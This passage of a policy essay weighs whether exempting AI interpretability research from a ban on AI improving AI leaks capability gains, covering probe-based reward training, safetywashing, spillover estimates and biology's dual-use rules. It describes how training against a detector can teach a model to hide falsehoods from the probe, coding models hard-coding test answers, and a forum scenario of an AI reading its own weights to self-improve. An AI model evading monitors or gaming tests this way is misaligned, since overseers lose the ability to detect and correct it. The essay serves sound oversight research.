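
### Is a more truthful model safer or more capable?

Chen and colleagues list hallucination as an alignment failure, and an exemption for safety research would probably cover work to reduce it. An invented legal citation or drug dose can harm a user. But paying customers also want correct answers, and a developer would advertise fewer hallucinations as an improvement.

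The RLFR results show both kinds of gain. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. Retractions make the model more honest about what it doesn't know, but only corrections give the user the right answer. Corrections therefore count as a capability gain if answering factual questions is a general task, which is hard to dispute.

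Other faults on Anthropic's list are similar. A coding model that hard-codes the answers to software tests is untrustworthy and also bad at programming. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) counts preventing reward hacking as both safety and capabilities work. Reducing social bias or power seeking is less closely connected to general ability.

Feature rewards can also serve commercial aims. Prasad and colleagues suggest that future work use them to reduce sycophancy and to make code or reasoning less verbose while preserving performance. Shorter reasoning of equal quality takes less compute, which counts as a capability gain under the improvement ban. The two projects would use almost the same method.

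### Choosing what a model learns

RLFR is the first demonstration of a larger plan that Goodfire calls intentional design. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, compares ordinary training to a machine without feedback. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants developers to use interpretability tools to see what a model is learning and correct it during the run.

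His example is a text that solves a maths problem in the style of a pirate. A model that trains on it gets better at maths and also learns to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, let g be the direction in which one training example would push the activations at a token, v a sparse autoencoder feature's direction and f its strength there. Then

effect on the feature = f × (v·g), averaged over the tokens

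In an invented case, a training example strengthens an arithmetic feature by 1.0 and a pirate feature by 1.2. A language model has already named both features, so a developer who wants only the arithmetic can see which part of the update to leave out. McGrath warns that simply deleting the pirate direction from the update fails, because the model learns to represent the same thing another way. He argues for methods that avoid "fighting backprop", the procedure that computes each update, and says that some have worked in Goodfire's experiments.

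In this plan, automatically written labels are used to control training. McGrath imagines a language model that follows a written constitution, monitors what each example would teach the target model, and decides what the target should keep. An AI system would then examine a model and decide how to change it at every step of training, so describing the model would no longer be a separate stage from changing it.

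McGrath expects this to help align models. He also expects training to need less data and to get far more from the same compute, which would be capability gains. He writes that Goodfire isn't trying to build superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. Another laboratory could still use the same techniques for that purpose.

### Does training on a detector ruin it?

Many safety researchers oppose this kind of training, even when its aim is safety. A detector gives a low reading if the model has stopped misbehaving, but also if it still misbehaves in a way the detector misses, so training that rewards low readings favours both outcomes.

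Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a probe for falsehood reads the direction v = (1, 0). When the model tells a journalist "Milan" and the true answer is "Rome", its activations are (3, 0), so the probe's reading is 3. Training the model with a penalty on this reading could teach it to answer "Rome". It could also shift the activations to (0, 3) while the answer stays "Milan". The reading would then be 0, and the developer could no longer use the probe to detect the false answer.

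In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi concludes that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the technique they use to inspect how the model produced it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

The main reply in Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, its summary of the RLFR paper, is that the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so no update can flow through the probe and teach the student to evade it. The probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, which Goodfire takes as evidence that it was easier for training to change the model's behaviour than its representations. Goodfire calls this "only a first data point", and Prasad and colleagues accept that the result might change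 with more training.

Hallucination is also a favourable case because Gemini could check the claims against the web, independently of the probes. That check would probably have shown whether the probes had begun to reward convincing falsehoods. Nobody has a comparable check for a hidden goal, so the result doesn't show that the method would be safe for training against deception.

The second defence in McGrath's essay is to use different tools for training and testing. Developers could guide training with tools that take little compute to run, such as sparse autoencoders, and keep activation oracles and interpretability agents for the final inspection. He concedes that this is still hypothetical, and that tools with shared assumptions may fail together.

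Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, gives a more conditional defence. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Zvi that straightforward training of this kind is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every problematic thought. He makes an exception for systems modelled on the brain that store beliefs and desires separately and update them in different ways. An interpretability tool could read the beliefs and help set the reward, but the reward would change only the desires, so training would put no direct pressure on the beliefs to become unreadable.

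Byrnes later added the correction that if such a system happened to have a deceptive plan that the tool missed, the reward could still teach it to repeat that plan. RLFR has the same gap. The frozen copy stops training from directly altering the detector's input, but false text that happens to score well is still rewarded, and the student will produce more of it.

Nanda thinks researchers should study these methods, because nobody yet knows which ones damage which tools. He points out that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason why activations should be off limits. He worries more about developers retraining a probe repeatedly during a run, since this could leave a model that no probe can read. A critic replied that people need at least one detector that training has never touched, and that laboratories will use any profitable method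 until somebody proves that it hides faults. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively favours more openness to training on imperfect stand-ins, but accepts that doing so also partly rewards hidden misbehaviour.

Nanda also guesses that using a model's internals only to improve capabilities, such as writing tidier code, would damage auditing much less than using them to make the model safe. If he is right, exempting safety research from the ban would allow the uses most likely to weaken safety tools and still block less damaging ones.

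### What the capability checks can show

Both studies report that the models kept their general abilities after the training. The agents' methods had to pass tests on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which measures how exactly a model follows instructions. Chen and colleagues disqualified a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

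With so few questions, a method could lose up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall is within the margin of error, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why all ten fell, even though the runs shared prompts and some models. Chen and colleagues say the test "rules out a collapse" but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged.

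The check in RLFR was broader but also imperfect. On ten standard benchmarks, most of the trained Gemma's scores were within a point of the original's. MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 26.3 to 27.3. However, the original Gemma scored only 23.3 on a set of harder maths problems, compared with the 83.8 Google had reported. Because the test underestimated the model's ability by so much, it may also have missed changes in that ability.

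These checks test for harm, so finding no decline doesn't rule out a gain. Chen and colleagues' rule has no upper limit, so a method that raised MMLU by ten points would pass. The tests would also miss many of the likely gains. MMLU and school maths problems don't measure whether a model invents facts in a long answer, cheats on a programming task or obeys a malicious web page, yet all of these affect how much useful work it can do.

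Benchmark scores also don't reflect savings in money and time. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps of training, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. If a loop like Claude's cut a developer's alignment training from ten weeks to one, the released model would have the same MMLU score but be ready nine weeks earlier, and the developer could move the freed researchers and chips to its next model.

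## How large is the spillover into capabilities, and can it be measured?

If a laboratory can't detect a capability gain in its own test scores, a regulator will find it even harder to judge an exemption by its effects. Safety researchers have argued for years about how much interpretability speeds up AI development, mostly from examples and intuition. Most of them were thinking of research done by humans, and the answer may change when AI systems do the work.

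### The case for almost no spillover

In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked people to stop advancing the frontier of AI capabilities and suggested that they study how modern AI systems work instead. A commenter replied that the two are hard to separate, because successful interpretability tools would be debugging tools, and engineers in fields such as computer graphics work much faster when they can see what each stage of a program is doing.

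Another commenter asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that interpretability had decisively influenced. They believed interpretability had so far produced "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", meaning almost no spillover. A third participant suggested Hyena, the successor to H3, but it turned out to be much worse than Transformers at recalling earlier text.

Gated attention is a better example, but interpretability's influence on it was hardly decisive. The challenge also sets a high standard. StreamingLLM and DuoAttention made models cheaper to run but not more accurate, so neither would count as a state-of-the-art advance in accuracy. Both count as capability gains under the improvement ban, which also covers cost.

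In a related discussion, another researcher objected that unreliability keeps companies from using AI, so safety work that makes models more reliable also makes them more valuable. The researcher thought the spillover from interpretability was often far from zero, but still expected the total effect of safety work to be small. By the researcher's estimate, if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even 10% more capabilities researchers would speed it up by only about 3%, because of crowding and the importance of compute. These figures are guesses, and they assume that safety researchers are a small minority.

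The same researcher proposed judging a project by its net effect:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of capabilities

X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. With X = 2, a project with 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration is worth 10 − 2 × 1 = 8, while a project with 1 unit of safety and no acceleration is worth 1. Somebody who accepts this formula could allow some spillover, but would need an estimate of it.

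### The defender's advantage

Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, argued that many kinds of interpretability have a defender's advantage, because they help researchers align models more than they help them build stronger ones. Research on walls likewise mostly helps defenders, while research on making viruses more dangerous mostly helps attackers.

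Hobbhahn thought interpretability's advantage to alignment over capabilities was clearest for general methods, such as finding circuits, and might almost disappear for a detailed study of one phenomenon. His example was Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a small network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule. If other researchers used that analysis to make models generalise sooner, training would become faster. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability worried him least, because it concerned toy models and could only improve large models indirectly. Hobbhahn agreed that the work helped alignment more than capabilities and supported publishing it.

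A defender's advantage is a ratio of safety gains to capabilities gains, but a ban on AI improving AI is meant to limit the total amount of progress. Suppose each interpretability project produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities. One project would barely affect the pace of AI development, but 10,000 projects would add 10,000 units of capabilities. Hobbhahn's argument can therefore justify interpretability research as a whole without showing that the ban would still work with an exemption.

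### If interpretability succeeds

Soares publicly supports interpretability research, but thinks success would make it dangerous. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. If it became good enough to matter strategically, he expected it to lead to serious capability improvements before it made AI safe. He argued that researchers should start working in private before then, and favoured a network across organisations whose members share findings and promise not to use them to push the frontier. He considered it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

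Defenders of interpretability often support Soares's argument without meaning to. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares people who think developers can manage without theories of how models work to epidemiologists who think they don't need genetics. It argues that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes that the field aim at debugging, which means tracing a failure to a mechanism, changing that mechanism predictably and certifying that the model still behaves as desired elsewhere. The commenter on Soares's post expected a similar tool to speed up capabilities.

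*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique by Charbel-Raphaël, argues that the field is unlikely to do much for safety, especially against deceptive models, and that successful interpretability could also help capabilities. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. If so, nobody can rule out either large safety benefits or large spillover in advance.

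These arguments make it hard to defend an exemption on the grounds that interpretability is both very useful and harmless. If interpretability continues to produce only labels, spillover will probably be small, but so will the gain in safety. If it lets people reliably correct a model's faults, they will probably also be able to correct the faults that limit its performance.

### Should researchers publish?

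The debate about publishing was at first mostly about research done by humans. Hobbhahn and a co-author found two capabilities papers that cited the research on induction heads as a core motivation, and the papers' authors confirmed this. Some researchers took this as a reason to share sensitive findings only with a trusted group. Others thought secrecy would keep out academics, whose support had helped safety policy. One person quoted in the comments on *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* thought unpublished research had only "niche uses" and that people should mostly avoid research that would be harmful if others knew about it.

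Another disagreement was about intentions. One researcher thought that people who aren't trying to advance capabilities needn't worry much about doing so by accident, because improvements are hard to find even for the many people trying to get better performance out of training. A critic answered that the nuclear physicists who studied fission weren't trying to build a weapon, and noted that Anthropic, the largest publisher of interpretability research, does develop more capable models.

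The critic thought that interpretability had already helped capabilities by teaching engineers how neural networks work. Articles by Chris Olah, a founder of the field who now works at Anthropic, appear in many machine learning courses. The other researcher doubted that the articles made anyone a better engineer, and expected a list of useful reading to consist mostly of advice on debugging and software libraries. The two discussed betting on the results of a survey of engineers. Such a survey would measure this indirect spillover unusually directly, although engineers may not know which ideas influenced them.

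If a laboratory did only interpretability research and released none of it, no developer could use its tools to make a model safer. If it shared the tools only with the leading AI companies, it would give them to the organisations best able to build stronger models. If it published everything, smaller developers and future AI systems could use the tools too. Language models learn from public text, so a future model might know how a published detector works and how to mislead it.

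Automation weakens the case for limiting progress through secrecy. Hobbhahn's trusted group and Soares's network both depend on researchers being able to agree not to use a finding. When a company runs the automated interpreters itself, it receives every finding before anyone decides whether to publish. For secrecy to work, the company would have to keep the findings from its own capabilities researchers, who may work on the same model.

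### An AI that reads its own internals

The most extreme worry concerns an AI system that interprets itself. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a 2023 forum post, describes a sequence of steps that could follow once an AI system is better than people in most fields:

1. The system studies its own weights and works out the algorithms they carry out.
2. It writes some or all of those algorithms as ordinary code.
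3. It improves the code, which is easier to reason about than billions of weights.
4. The improved system repeats the process without an expensive training run.

In this scenario, limiting training compute would do little to slow the system. The post called for laboratories to prevent AI systems from examining their own weights, and opposed handing interpretability to intelligent machines. It accepted narrow tools and still supported automating interpretability at the time.

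The argument depends on several assumptions, which the author listed. One is that people or AI systems can turn a neural network into code at all. Another is that such code would run efficiently. The author considered this the shakiest assumption because today's chips are very good at the large multiplications that neural networks use. They also said they were not an expert on neural networks. One commenter replied that safety researchers usually mean interpretation by a separate AI tool, not by the model itself. The author answered that a model could use the same tools on itself.

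Current results are far from this scenario, since none of the circuit or labelling projects described so far turned a language model into working code. But an AI system could speed up progress without rewriting itself, by using what it learns about one model to choose training data for the next. Claude Sonnet 5 did this for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, although it relied on behavioural audits and not on the model's internals.

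### Recording capability next to safety

The commenter who saw almost no spillover also proposed that researchers check for it by recording a general capability score alongside the safety score when they test a safety method. Suppose a method is meant to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. If detection rises from 60% to 80% while the model's general accuracy stays at 70%, the method has improved safety without improving capabilities. If accuracy also rises to 75%, the method has spillover.

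Comparing a model's capability scores before and after applying a safety method is inexpensive, and it works reasonably well when the method changes the model. It doesn't work for descriptive research, which produces things like labels, circuit diagrams and reports from auditing agents. These leave the target model unchanged, so its capability score can't change, and every such project would pass whether or not an engineer later used its findings.

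Even for methods that change a model, small gains are hard to detect. If two models are each right about 70% of the time and answer separate sets of questions, each must answer about 16,000 questions to distinguish a difference of one percentage point from chance at the usual 95% level. A difference of 0.2 points requires about 400,000 questions per model. Giving both models the same questions reduces these numbers, but a few hundred questions, as in Chen and colleagues' checks, can reveal only large changes.

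Researchers may also stop recording capability if nobody requires it. Ren, Basart and colleagues point out in *Safetywashing* (2024) that early work on models' resistance to corrupted images used measures that controlled for general ability, but later work moved away from them.

### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks rather than individual projects, to find out which safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. A developer that had only trained a bigger model could present its higher score on such a benchmark as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

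They began with 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and ran separate analyses for 27 base models and 26 chat models. They put each group's scores in a table, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard method, principal component analysis, then found the weighted combination of columns on which the models differed most:

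capability score of a model = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ to z₁₂ are the model's rescaled scores, and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights the method finds. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. For example, Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

For each safety benchmark, they then compared the models' ranking with their ranking on the capability score. The Spearman correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With n models and no ties, and with d as the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

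ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on a safety benchmark. The squared differences add up to 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and the benchmark mostly tracks capability. If the safety ranks were 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, the squared differences would add up to 22 and ρ would be −0.1.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The table gives some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

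| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, for research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| TAP | Resistance to automatically written jailbreaks | −42.8% |
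| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated with capability. More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more sycophantic. The results suggest that reducing sycophancy is a separate goal from improving capability, while a better score on TruthfulQA may only mean that a model knows more.

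Two measures of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, show how capability can enter a safety score unnoticed. For a model that is always equally confident, let c be its confidence and p the share of answers that it gets right. A simple version of the Brier score, where lower is better, is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while an overconfident model that is 99% confident and right 90% of the time scores about 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that uses only the calibration error.

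### What the correlations miss

Ren and colleagues did not include interpretability, because it lacked well-established benchmarks. Even with good benchmarks, their method would measure whether more capable models get better safety scores, not whether safety research leads to more capable models. Scores on a benchmark for finding a model's circuits might not correlate with capability, yet an engineer could still use those circuits to design a cheaper model. Conversely, researchers might raise a model's TruthfulQA score by teaching it to admit ignorance, which need not improve its other abilities. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

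Neither method captures most of the gains in earlier cases. Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks in 2023, and Alibaba released a model with gated attention in 2025. A test run alongside the 2023 finding would have recorded no gain from the gate, which did not yet exist. Capability scores also leave out savings in time and money, and would miss a finding that led a laboratory to abandon a bad design.

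Tracing a new model's influences backwards can reveal some delayed gains. Researchers could read the papers behind new models and ask the developers whether they would have made the same change without the interpretability finding. The evidence about H3 came from roughly this method. But developers may cite a finding that only inspired them or forget one that helped, and nobody can observe what they would have built if induction heads had not been discovered.

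A better experiment is possible when the researchers are AI agents, because a laboratory can run the same agent many times. It could ask 50 agents to make a small model better or cheaper within a fixed compute budget, and give 50 others the same task plus a library of recent interpretability findings. A difference between the groups too large to be chance would directly measure the library's usefulness. The findings would have to be newer than the agents' training data, or the first group might already know them. The experiment would still miss uses that take years to discover. It would also break the improvement ban unless the regulator allowed AI systems to improve small models for measurement.

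### Incentives to find and relabel gains

Spillover also depends on whether people are looking for capability gains. Goodfire raised new funding in 2026, and its investors presumably expect its tools to make money. Two of the company's aims, reducing hallucinations and training models on less data, have obvious commercial value. Some policy advocates present interpretability as a national advantage, which gives governments a reason to want its findings used in stronger models. These incentives don't make the research less useful for safety, but a spillover rate estimated from the years when academics did much of the work may be too low now that the field has customers.

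A laboratory's interpretability team may face similar pressure. Two people disagreed about this in the debate about publishing, though neither offered much evidence. One argued that such a team wants to impress colleagues who are mostly excited about capabilities. The other thought it more likely that the team chose its research almost autonomously and that the company influenced it mostly through hiring and culture.

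An exemption would add an incentive to call work safety research. Ren and colleagues describe how this already happens. Other researchers tend to treat anything from a safety team as safety work, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe capabilities research as safety research to win grants. Under a ban with an exemption, companies would also need the label to use their AI systems for the work.

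### Why volume matters

Even an honest label and a low spillover rate may not be enough if AI systems do far more interpretability research than people ever did. Suppose that capability progress is proportional to

H + sE

where H is the number of human capabilities researchers, E is the amount of AI interpretability research, measured in researcher-equivalents (the work of one human researcher), and s is the spillover rate. If s is 2%, 100 researcher-equivalents of interpretability add as much to capabilities as two capabilities researchers. All the figures below are invented for illustration.

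With H = 1,000 and E = 20,000, a spillover rate of 2% adds 400 researcher-equivalents to capabilities, so progress is 40% faster. A rate of 0.2% adds 40, so progress is 4% faster. The table compares these figures with a field of 50 human interpretability researchers.

| Interpretability research | Extra progress if s = 2% | Extra progress if s = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 human researchers | 0.1% | 0.01% |
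| 20,000 AI researcher-equivalents | 40% | 4% |
| 200,000 AI researcher-equivalents | 400% | 40% |

At the same 2% spillover rate, human interpretability research barely affects the pace of AI development, while automated interpretability research undoes much of the ban on AI improving AI. So the exemption could fail even if the human research has been as harmless as its defenders say.

The calculation gives too large a result because it assumes that compute never limits progress and that each additional researcher adds as much as the last. In Greenblatt's formula, with compute held fixed, progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55, which reduces the 40% to about 20% and the 4% to about 2%. The researcher who guessed that 10% more capabilities researchers would add 3% to progress implied even stronger diminishing returns, which would reduce the figures to about 11% and 1%. The effect is still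 large at the higher spillover rate.

The spillover rate may also change as the volume of research grows. Thousands of agents might label the same features repeatedly, and 1,000 human engineers couldn't read the work of 20,000 researchers. Under a ban on AI improving AI, those engineers would have to turn the findings into better models themselves, so their attention could limit the gain more than compute does. This limit would weaken if other AI systems were allowed to pick out the useful findings, or if findings went directly into training. The rate would also rise if agents deliberately searched for findings that engineers can use.

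A regulator could turn the formula around and ask what spillover rate is tolerable:

highest acceptable s = (acceptable extra progress × H) / E

If H = 1,000 and E = 20,000, s must stay below 0.05% to keep the extra progress below 1%. At that rate, all 20,000 AI researcher-equivalents would add as much to capabilities as ten people, and a capability test on any one project would almost certainly not detect the spillover.

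## Could the rules for dual-use biology research be a template?

A regulator who can't detect spillover in test scores could ask experts to judge each project in advance. Biology has more than a decade of experience with this. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate research whose results others could readily misapply to cause serious harm. For example, learning why one strain of flu spreads faster than another may help somebody design a vaccine, but it may also help somebody build a weapon. Hobbhahn credited interpretability with a defender's advantage and gave research on making viruses more dangerous as an example of an attacker's advantage, so biology's rules deal with a harder case.

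The approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on purpose. Under an exemption for safety research, a laboratory has to show what its work is for, and it can nearly always find a safety purpose. *When Intent Isn't Enough* (Impact Ethics, 2026) argues that the idea of dual use is helpful because it moves attention from intent to responsibility and risk management.

### From the Fink report to the bird flu papers

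In 2004 a US National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published what became known as the Fink report. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) traces the most widely accepted definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) to that report. The definition covers research that, given current knowledge, could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that somebody could directly misuse to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A mere possibility of misuse isn't enough, just as nobody holds a manufacturer responsible when someone commits a crime with its kitchen knife.

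The report also named experiments of concern, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread. In 2007 the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity settled on seven categories. Wain-Hobson (2026) writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes in today's US policy had already appeared in the Fink report, which he calls excellent but neglected.

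Two episodes turned the definition into policy. In 2005, researchers published a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that the researchers gave "historical curiosity" as a motive, and added only in a late revision that the fundamental purpose was to protect public health. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. They also defended the work as essential to public health, which other scientists disputed. Restrictions on publishing the results lasted a few months, and the papers appeared in 2012 after one team revised its article. A freeze on federal funding for such work lasted until 2017.

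By the time outsiders debated the H5N1 experiments, the viruses already existed, and reviewers could control only the text of two papers. This was a strong argument for reviewing projects earlier.

### Fifteen agents, seven effects

The first policy for federal agencies followed in March 2012. Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), a project needed review if it met two conditions. It had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, and researchers had to aim for or reasonably expect one of seven effects:

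1. making the agent more harmful
2. undermining immunity or a vaccine
3. making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
4. helping it survive or spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making a population more susceptible to it
7. creating a listed agent that no longer exists in nature

The agency then decided whether the project counted as dual-use research of concern (DURC). A 2014 policy gave duties to the universities and other institutions that did the research, and 2017 guidance added a review for experiments on potential pandemic pathogens.

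In May 2024 the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* combined all three earlier policies and divided the research it covered into two categories. Category 1 kept the two conditions and expanded the list of agents. Under Virginia Tech's staff guide, *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*, the researcher notifies the funder of a match, and the funder decides whether the project belongs in the category. Category 2 covered work that could reasonably create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, even if the original pathogen posed no such threat.

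The 2024 rules also described work that normally fell outside Category 2, in effect a written exemption. Examples in a Texas Tech University appendix include basic studies of a virus's properties and tests of antiviral drugs against circulating viruses. But the drug tests are exempt only if nobody reasonably expects them to produce a resistant strain with enhanced pandemic potential, so calling a project drug development isn't enough to exempt it.

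The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, and ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, announced on its page *High Consequence Research Oversight* that agencies would revise or replace the policy. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the order told agencies to end support for certain gain-of-function research by foreign entities. Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Agencies also had to suspend other dangerous gain-of-function research until a new framework was ready.

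The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It has no list of agents, so a project with any biological agent can fall under the policy if the work could lead to one of seven outcomes, close to those of 2012, and to significant negative consequences for society. Federal agencies may not fund a project that seeks or achieves such an outcome, or has a substantial risk of doing so. If a project only has the potential to do so, they may fund it after an independent review. The policy set deadlines of 90 days for creating the national review board, 120 days for agencies' guidance (17 November) and 180 days for the institutions' own committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review bodies exist.

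### How a project goes through review

The 2026 procedure is the most detailed version, and it starts with the person who runs the project.

1. The principal investigator decides whether the work could lead to a listed outcome and confirms the answer in writing before applying for money.
2. If the answer is yes or maybe, the investigator and a committee at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee has at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.
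3. If an agency wants to fund the project, the investigator and committee write a fuller assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan might change the experiments, restrict access to the laboratory or limit how the team shares information.
4. A national board reviews these documents, ideally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency. In an emergency it can take 30 days or less.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the plan becomes a condition of the money, and the committee checks the work at least once a year.
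6. Before publication, the authors tell any journal that asks which precautions they took. Journals may add a stricter review than usual.

The investigator must also keep checking during the work. If the project may have become the prohibited kind, the team must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year.

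Under the 2012 policy, a mitigation plan allowed dual-use research of concern to continue with precautions. If precautions weren't enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redactions, classify the research or stop the funding. Under the 2026 policy, the plan must ensure that the prohibited outcome never occurs.

### How well the rules have worked

Some of the best-known cases fell outside the rules. In 2017 it emerged that a team at the University of Alberta had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed extinct, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The US list of effects included re-creating an extinct agent, but horsepox wasn't on the list of agents, and the team worked in Canada with money from a private company.

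In 2022 researchers at Boston University gave the original strain of the Covid-19 virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant. An official at the agency that had funded related work said the researchers should have told the agency about the plan beforehand. The university replied that it had no duty to report the experiments because it had paid for them itself.

Both cases show the limits of a rule that depends on funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes overlapping policies, some of which apply only to listed agents and some only to federally funded work. The 2026 policy is no longer limited to listed agents, but its reach still depends on federal funding. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that covering all US researchers would take a new statute. Institutions that receive no federal life sciences money are only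 "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures.

The other persistent complaint is that the rules are vaguely worded. Grinbaum and Adomaitis write that the advisory board's recommendations had little lasting effect on science, partly because biologists couldn't apply them. Scientists had to consider "credible" or "plausible" scenarios, including some that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across 14 kinds of damage. When the government reviewed its policies in 2022, *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* found "substantial gaps" in them.

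Dropping the list has not settled the matter. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the new wording will complicate decisions. Under the policy, experts must expect an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", so technical possibility is not enough. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) points out that much now depends on whether a project has a "substantial risk" of an outcome or only the potential for one. One honest committee could easily end a project that another would allow.

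Some biologists think the rules already go too far. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness. Nobody has a good measure of how many disasters the rules have prevented or how many useful experiments they have discouraged, so both sides argue mainly from individual cases.

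### Proposals to carry the rules into AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose treating research on powerful generative AI, including language models, as dual-use research of concern (DURC). They rewrite the seven biological categories to fit it. For example, they replace resistance to treatment and detection with behaviour that developers can't predict or detect. They replace a change in the species an agent infects with the falling cost of building a model, which widens the range of people who can misuse one.

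These categories fit so many language models that a committee using them would have to consider nearly every project on large language models, whereas a biosafety committee can ignore most biology. Grinbaum and Adomaitis don't want to prohibit the research, however, and much of the value they see in the label is political, because it would show how seriously society takes the technology. Their recommendations include testing models for abuse, marking machine-written text and dividing responsibility among developers, users and others.

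Grinbaum and Adomaitis also acknowledge drawbacks. DURC rules could obstruct the open publication of models and burden small teams with paperwork. The benefits of a general-purpose model are hard to weigh because it has no single purpose. Above all, the rules rely on public funding, while private companies pay for most of the leading models. They concede that any such framework would lack "teeth".

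Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, examines the challenges of applying dual-use frameworks to AI and argues that precautions should begin early in the research process because AI is so hard to govern. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues offer researchers who work on language a checklist and a narrower definition of dual use: the intentional and harmful reuse of technology. That definition doesn't cover a laboratory that uses a finding to make its own next model cheaper.

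*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes institutional review for AI systems that do research that carries chemical or biological risks, along with logs, access controls and human approval of dangerous experiments. It recommends aiming controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions instead of restricting whole fields. The same reasoning counts against exempting a whole field, since some interpretability projects are much more likely than others to speed up AI development.

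### A draft list of effects for interpretability

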